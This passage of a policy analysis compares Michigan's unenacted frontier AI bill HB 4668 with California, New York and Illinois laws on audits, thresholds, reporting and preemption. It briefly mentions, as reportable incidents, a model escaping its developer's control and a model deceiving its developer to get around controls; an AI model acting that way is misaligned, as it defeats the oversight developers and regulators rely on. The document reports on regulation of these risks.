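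The claim that the bill would drive AI development out of Michigan is weak. Bolema predicted that development would go "likely to China or other Asian economies", and wrote that companies would have an incentive to move to a more welcoming state. NetChoice made a similar argument against a different Michigan bill, on children's use of AI. But HB 4668 applies to a large developer wherever it is. Even if judges limited the law to companies that do business in Michigan, a developer could avoid it only by giving up its Michigan customers, not by moving an office from Ann Arbor to Ohio. The state also has little of this industry to lose, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

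Competition with China is a more serious concern. The bill treats American and Chinese developers alike, but a Chinese developer with no American business might find a Michigan court easier to ignore, which could leave American companies with costs that their rivals escape. Those costs would be mainly for reports, records and audits. The bill does not require a company to delay a model unless its own protocol does or a court orders it, and developers could redact trade secrets and information that might harm national security. The costs seem unlikely to decide a race between companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing, and Bolema gave no estimate of them.

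Bolema also contrasted the bill with President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he wrongly called an executive order. CSIS read the plan differently, finding that it called for less regulation but also for research on controlling AI systems and better ways to test them, aims it shared with several state bills. He could have made more of the plan's recommendation to limit federal AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. Michigan could lose funding this way even if no company leaves.

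Bolema was right that a company could breach HB 4668 without harming anyone. The attorney general could seek a fine for a missing report alone. But the bill gives no basis for the class actions he predicted. At most, someone injured in an AI-assisted attack might use a company's failure to follow its protocol as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, which would benefit only lawyers whose clients had suffered a loss.

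### Open models, overlapping laws and auditors

The Chamber's objections were shorter and in some respects better. The Chamber called HB 4668 "well-intentioned" but "overly burdensome and impractical", and warned that it would discourage collaboration in open-source communities and be complicated to enforce. It did not say which of the bill's duties were impractical, though some would be for developers of open models.

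The protocol has to cover misuse and modification by others, as well as emergency response. A developer that releases its model's weights can't suspend a dangerous user or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it, so it has to take nearly all its precautions before release. The Michigan Legislature softened the requirements in places. The protocol's security measures need to protect only models "within the large developer's control", and the bill does not require a shutdown switch. Even so, a cautious developer might keep a powerful model closed. The Chamber feared this loss of openness, though some supporters of the bill would welcome it.

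The bill is less clear about companies that adapt an open model than about those that only use one. A start-up might spend $50,000 adapting an open model that took $150 million worth of computing power to train. It has arguably developed a new foundation model, and the bill does not specify whether the original $150 million counts towards the new model's cost, though one more sentence in the definition would have settled this. The sensible answer is no, because otherwise a tiny company could become a "large developer".

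No governor had yet signed a law of this kind when the Chamber warned of a patchwork of state laws, but its prediction has since proved accurate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI.

CSIS found that the main state bills all require developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them, so one core document could serve several states. The extra work of complying with a fourth law would come from the differences, such as whether an outside audit is compulsory and how quickly a company must report an incident. HB 4668 has no clause that treats compliance with another state's law as enough for Michigan, so a developer could reuse an audit from elsewhere only if it covered everything Michigan required.

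A single federal law would remove most of this duplication, and the Chamber and Doris largely agreed on this. But the Chamber did not explain who should check the companies while Congress decided. Waiting would do little harm if catastrophic risks were decades away. Doris thought they were a year or so away, and the Chamber did not address that estimate in its announcement. Someone who shares his view will probably accept some duplicated paperwork.

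The audit is the bill's most obvious new expense. Its cost would depend much more on the complexity of a company's protocol and models than on the company's size. A hypothetical $2 million audit would equal 2 per cent of the computing budget of a developer that had just reached the $100 million threshold, but only 0.02 per cent for one that spent $10 billion. NetChoice complained that the audits and disclosures in the Tennessee bill would favour large incumbents over new companies, an objection that has some merit among the companies HB 4668 covers.

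Michigan would also need enough suitable auditors. Experts in corporate compliance are common, but many experts in the safety of foundation models work for the companies that need auditing. Few developers meet the spending tests, so the state would not need many auditors, but an auditor with only three or four possible clients would risk much of its income by offending one. The bill does not provide for licensing or training auditors, and the word "reputable" gives developers little guidance when few firms in the field have had time to earn a reputation.

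### The silence of the AI companies

No AI company appears to have taken a public position on HB 4668. But in August 2025, between the two committee meetings, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. All three also belong to NetChoice, according to Bridge Michigan, though NetChoice's arguments about Michigan and Tennessee concerned other bills.

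Anthropic came closest to the supporters' side. It proposed a transparency framework for the largest developers, which legislators could adopt at state, federal or international level. CSIS describes the framework as one of the lightest approaches it compared, and supporting it did not commit Anthropic to Michigan's compulsory audit. The companies may have thought a Michigan bill with one sponsor was unlikely to pass, or preferred to focus on Washington, where a single success could override every state's laws.

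## California, New York and Illinois legislate while the Michigan bill waits, September 2025 to December 2026

On 29 September 2025, eleven days after the Michigan House sent HB 4668 to its third committee, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first state law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2026.

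Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The changes she had negotiated with legislators required a second bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

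New York's second bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the text that legislators had passed in June 2025 with one that follows California's law, often word for word. The new text dropped the $100 million spending test and the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Illinois then used most of the same wording. HB 4668 had seemed similar to New York's RAISE Act in 2025, but by mid-2026 it differed from the other three states' measures. Comparisons published in the summer of 2025, including Phillips-Robins and Singer's, describe California and New York drafts that never took effect.

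### The four texts compared

The main differences appear in the final texts of the New York law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*:

| | Michigan HB 4668 (not enacted) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | One model with $5 million of computing power, and $100 million in total within 12 months | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
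| Harm threshold | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | As California | As California |
| Published protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Reports | Public, at least every 90 days | Public, with each new or substantially modified model; confidential summaries on internal use, normally every three months | As California | As California |
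| Incident deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Employee protection | All employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents | None in the act | As California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation; $500 for retaliation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |
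| Start date | 1 January 2026 in the text | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; protocol and audit 1 January 2028 |

The size tests would cover different companies. A start-up that spent $150 million on computing and had no revenue would have every duty under HB 4668. In the other states it would have only lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting incidents, and only if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers. The Michigan bill would stop covering a company like the hypothetical Huron a year after it stopped training. California and New York cover any developer that "has trained" a model above the limit, so if one of Huron's models had passed it, Huron would keep its full duties there while its revenue stayed above $500 million.

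*SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for the Assembly's floor debate, includes a letter criticizing California's revenue test from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet. They argued that small companies could build dangerous models too, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made the same complaint about SB 1047, and the expert group he appointed after vetoing it had warned against thresholds based on a company's general size. The group said such thresholds could also catch big firms in other industries that were only exploring AI. HB 4668 largely avoids catching those firms because it counts only computing power used for models, but it could still miss small companies that build dangerous models.

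The enacted laws have a lower casualty threshold than the Michigan bill but cover fewer cyberattacks. Under all three, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks and then directed the attack itself, the laws would not count it as a risk that developers must plan for, even if the damage ran to billions of dollars. HB 4668 would, because it includes any cyberattack "assisted by" a model. SB 53 had similar wording in July 2025 but lost it in September. Doris warned the Michigan committee about models helping human hackers, so on this point HB 4668 fits its supporters' case better than the enacted laws do. The other states go further on loss of control. Their laws list a model's escape from its developer's control as a separate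 kind of incident, while HB 4668 requires developers only to allow for it in their testing.

HB 4668's reporting rules are stricter mainly for models that a company has not released. The bill would make developers report publicly on the most dangerous model in their laboratories, while the other states receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, on a schedule that the developer can propose to change. For released models, the three enacted laws require earlier disclosure. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release, whereas the Michigan bill would let Huron wait 109 days to explain why it released its second model. The enacted laws also require a developer that changes its protocol to publish a justification within 30 days, but HB 4668 requires it to publish only the change.

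The lack of an incident deadline is a weakness in HB 4668, though a smaller one than it appears in the table. In the other states, most reportable incidents involve death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone. An earlier version of SB 53 did cover such thefts. The main exception to the injury requirement is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That is close to the behaviour Kroth worried about, and under the Michigan bill a developer could decide whether to report it.

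HB 4668's whistleblower protections cover more people than those in California and Illinois, but they are weaker. California and Illinois protect a safety employee who reports a problem to a manager with the authority to fix it, while the Michigan bill bans retaliation only for reports to public authorities. In California, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Michigan bill instead requires an employee who was about to report to meet that standard.

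The other three states also assigned someone to read the reports. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write new reporting rules and charges its costs to the large developers. Illinois collects fees for the same purpose. California relies on its Office of Emergency Services, and legislative staff thought this might cost up to the low millions of dollars a year. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the size thresholds annually. These arrangements partly address Breen's question at the first hearing about how a law could keep up with the technology. HB 4668 has no equivalent. It would, however, let Michigan's attorney general ask a court to stop an imminent critical risk, while the enforcement sections of the other three laws provide only for civil penalties.

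### The audit disappears and returns

Legislators in California and New York considered outside audits and dropped them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final New York act omits the audits and whistleblower protections contained in earlier drafts.

California legislators added an audit requirement to their bill late and soon removed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. Newsom's expert group had recommended outside assessments. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give what the analysis called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. HB 4668 set its first audits for 2026. The committee approved the amended bill without a dissenting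 vote, despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

By 5 September, California's SB 53 no longer included the audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's second hearing on 11 September, listed this removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators made further changes.

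These groups' objections to the audit itself are less clear, because the letter in the floor analysis was written after the audit was removed. The letter objects to the risk of exposing trade secrets, to fines for "a possible paperwork error" and to the lack of a 60-day period for correcting mistakes. An auditor with access to internal documents would add to the first two concerns, so they were probably among the reasons for opposing the audit.

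Anthropic supported SB 53 after the audit requirement was removed. In a letter to legislators, it said that without the law, competition might increasingly push AI companies to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. Doris had made much the same argument in Lansing, but Anthropic was acknowledging the pressure as one of the competing companies. The letter is not evidence that any company had given in to that pressure, or that Anthropic would have accepted Michigan's audit requirement. Doris's group, the Secure AI Project, was one of SB 53's three sponsors, and the September analysis still listed it as a sponsor after that change. Five days after the California amendments, the Michigan committee advanced a bill that still required an audit.

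The Illinois General Assembly had at least two frontier AI proposals in its 2025–26 session. Representative Daniel Didech's *HB4705* combined rules for frontier models with child protection rules for chatbots, and its synopsis included third-party audits. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced *SB3312* on 3 February 2026. Its synopsis mentions a published framework and incident reports but no audit. SB 315 took its title and much of its structure from Edly-Allen's bill and added an audit. Didech was the House sponsor of SB 315, which probably helps explain the addition. In the Daily Herald, he compared the law to the safeguards that governments built around cars, electricity and air travel without banning any of them.

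Illinois also made the audit easier for companies to accept. They have until 2028 to prepare, though California's draft would have given them two more years. A developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes only material deviations, whereas HB 4668 would require the auditor to include minor lapses too.

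But Illinois is much stricter about who may conduct the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The report must name the auditors and disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Michigan's bill allows 90 days and has no comparable rules on independence. If Michigan legislators want an audit that the public can trust, the Illinois version is the better model. California legislators have also returned to the subject. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI safety standards, opens with a quotation praising audits.

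Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. The texts mostly support the second view, since a developer can use the same definitions and nearly the same framework in all three states. HB 4668 would make state rules less uniform because it measures companies, disasters and reporting periods differently. The Michigan Chamber's complaint about conflicting state rules therefore applies more strongly to this bill than to the laws that passed, and it has grown stronger since the Chamber made it.

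### Pressure from Washington

The federal government kept trying to limit state AI laws after the Senate rejected the moratorium. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself; only an act of Congress or a valid federal rule based on one can. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

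The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year preemption of state rules, and senators were discussing AI legislation in September. Nessel asked Congress that month to regulate AI, but she may still have wanted to keep state powers, since she had opposed the 2025 moratorium because it offered nothing to replace them.

The enacted laws make some provision for a federal standard. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard included comparable independent audits. None of these clauses would protect a state law that Congress had expressly preempted, and SB 53 has a clause yielding to federal law in that case. HB 4668 has neither kind of clause. Michigan has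 no frontier AI law for Congress to override, so it has less at stake than the other three states, but the prospect of preemption gives its legislators a reason to wait.

### The Michigan bill's last recorded steps

HB 4668 reached the Committee on Communications and Technology on 11 September 2025, according to MichiganVotes. On 18 September, the Michigan House of Representatives reassigned the bill and 12 others from that committee among four committees, on motions by Representative Posthumus. HB 4668 went to Regulatory Reform, along with bills on age checks for social media, adult material online and rental agreements.

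The House journal gives no reason for the transfers. The 13 bills covered very different subjects and moved in one sitting, so the transfers look more like an effort to clear the committee's workload than an attack on AI regulation. The House briefly placed HB 4668 on second reading, when members can amend a bill before the final vote, but only as a formality before sending it to the next committee. LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* lists another referral on 19 March 2026 but does not name the committee, which was apparently Communications and Technology again.

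Neither the Chamber nor anyone else can therefore be said to have defeated the bill. The only recorded committee vote was 10 to 0 in favour of transferring it. There is also little sign that House leaders wanted it to pass. In July 2025 Bloomberg Government had predicted gridlock, and a bill from the Republican-controlled House would also have needed approval from the Democratic-controlled Senate. Lack of interest could explain the delay just as well as opposition.

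The referral in March 2026 is the last step on record. Unfinished bills in Michigan carry over from odd-numbered years but lapse at the end of even-numbered ones, so HB 4668 will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. A member of the new House could reintroduce it in 2027 with a new number and start date, and it would have to begin again in committee.
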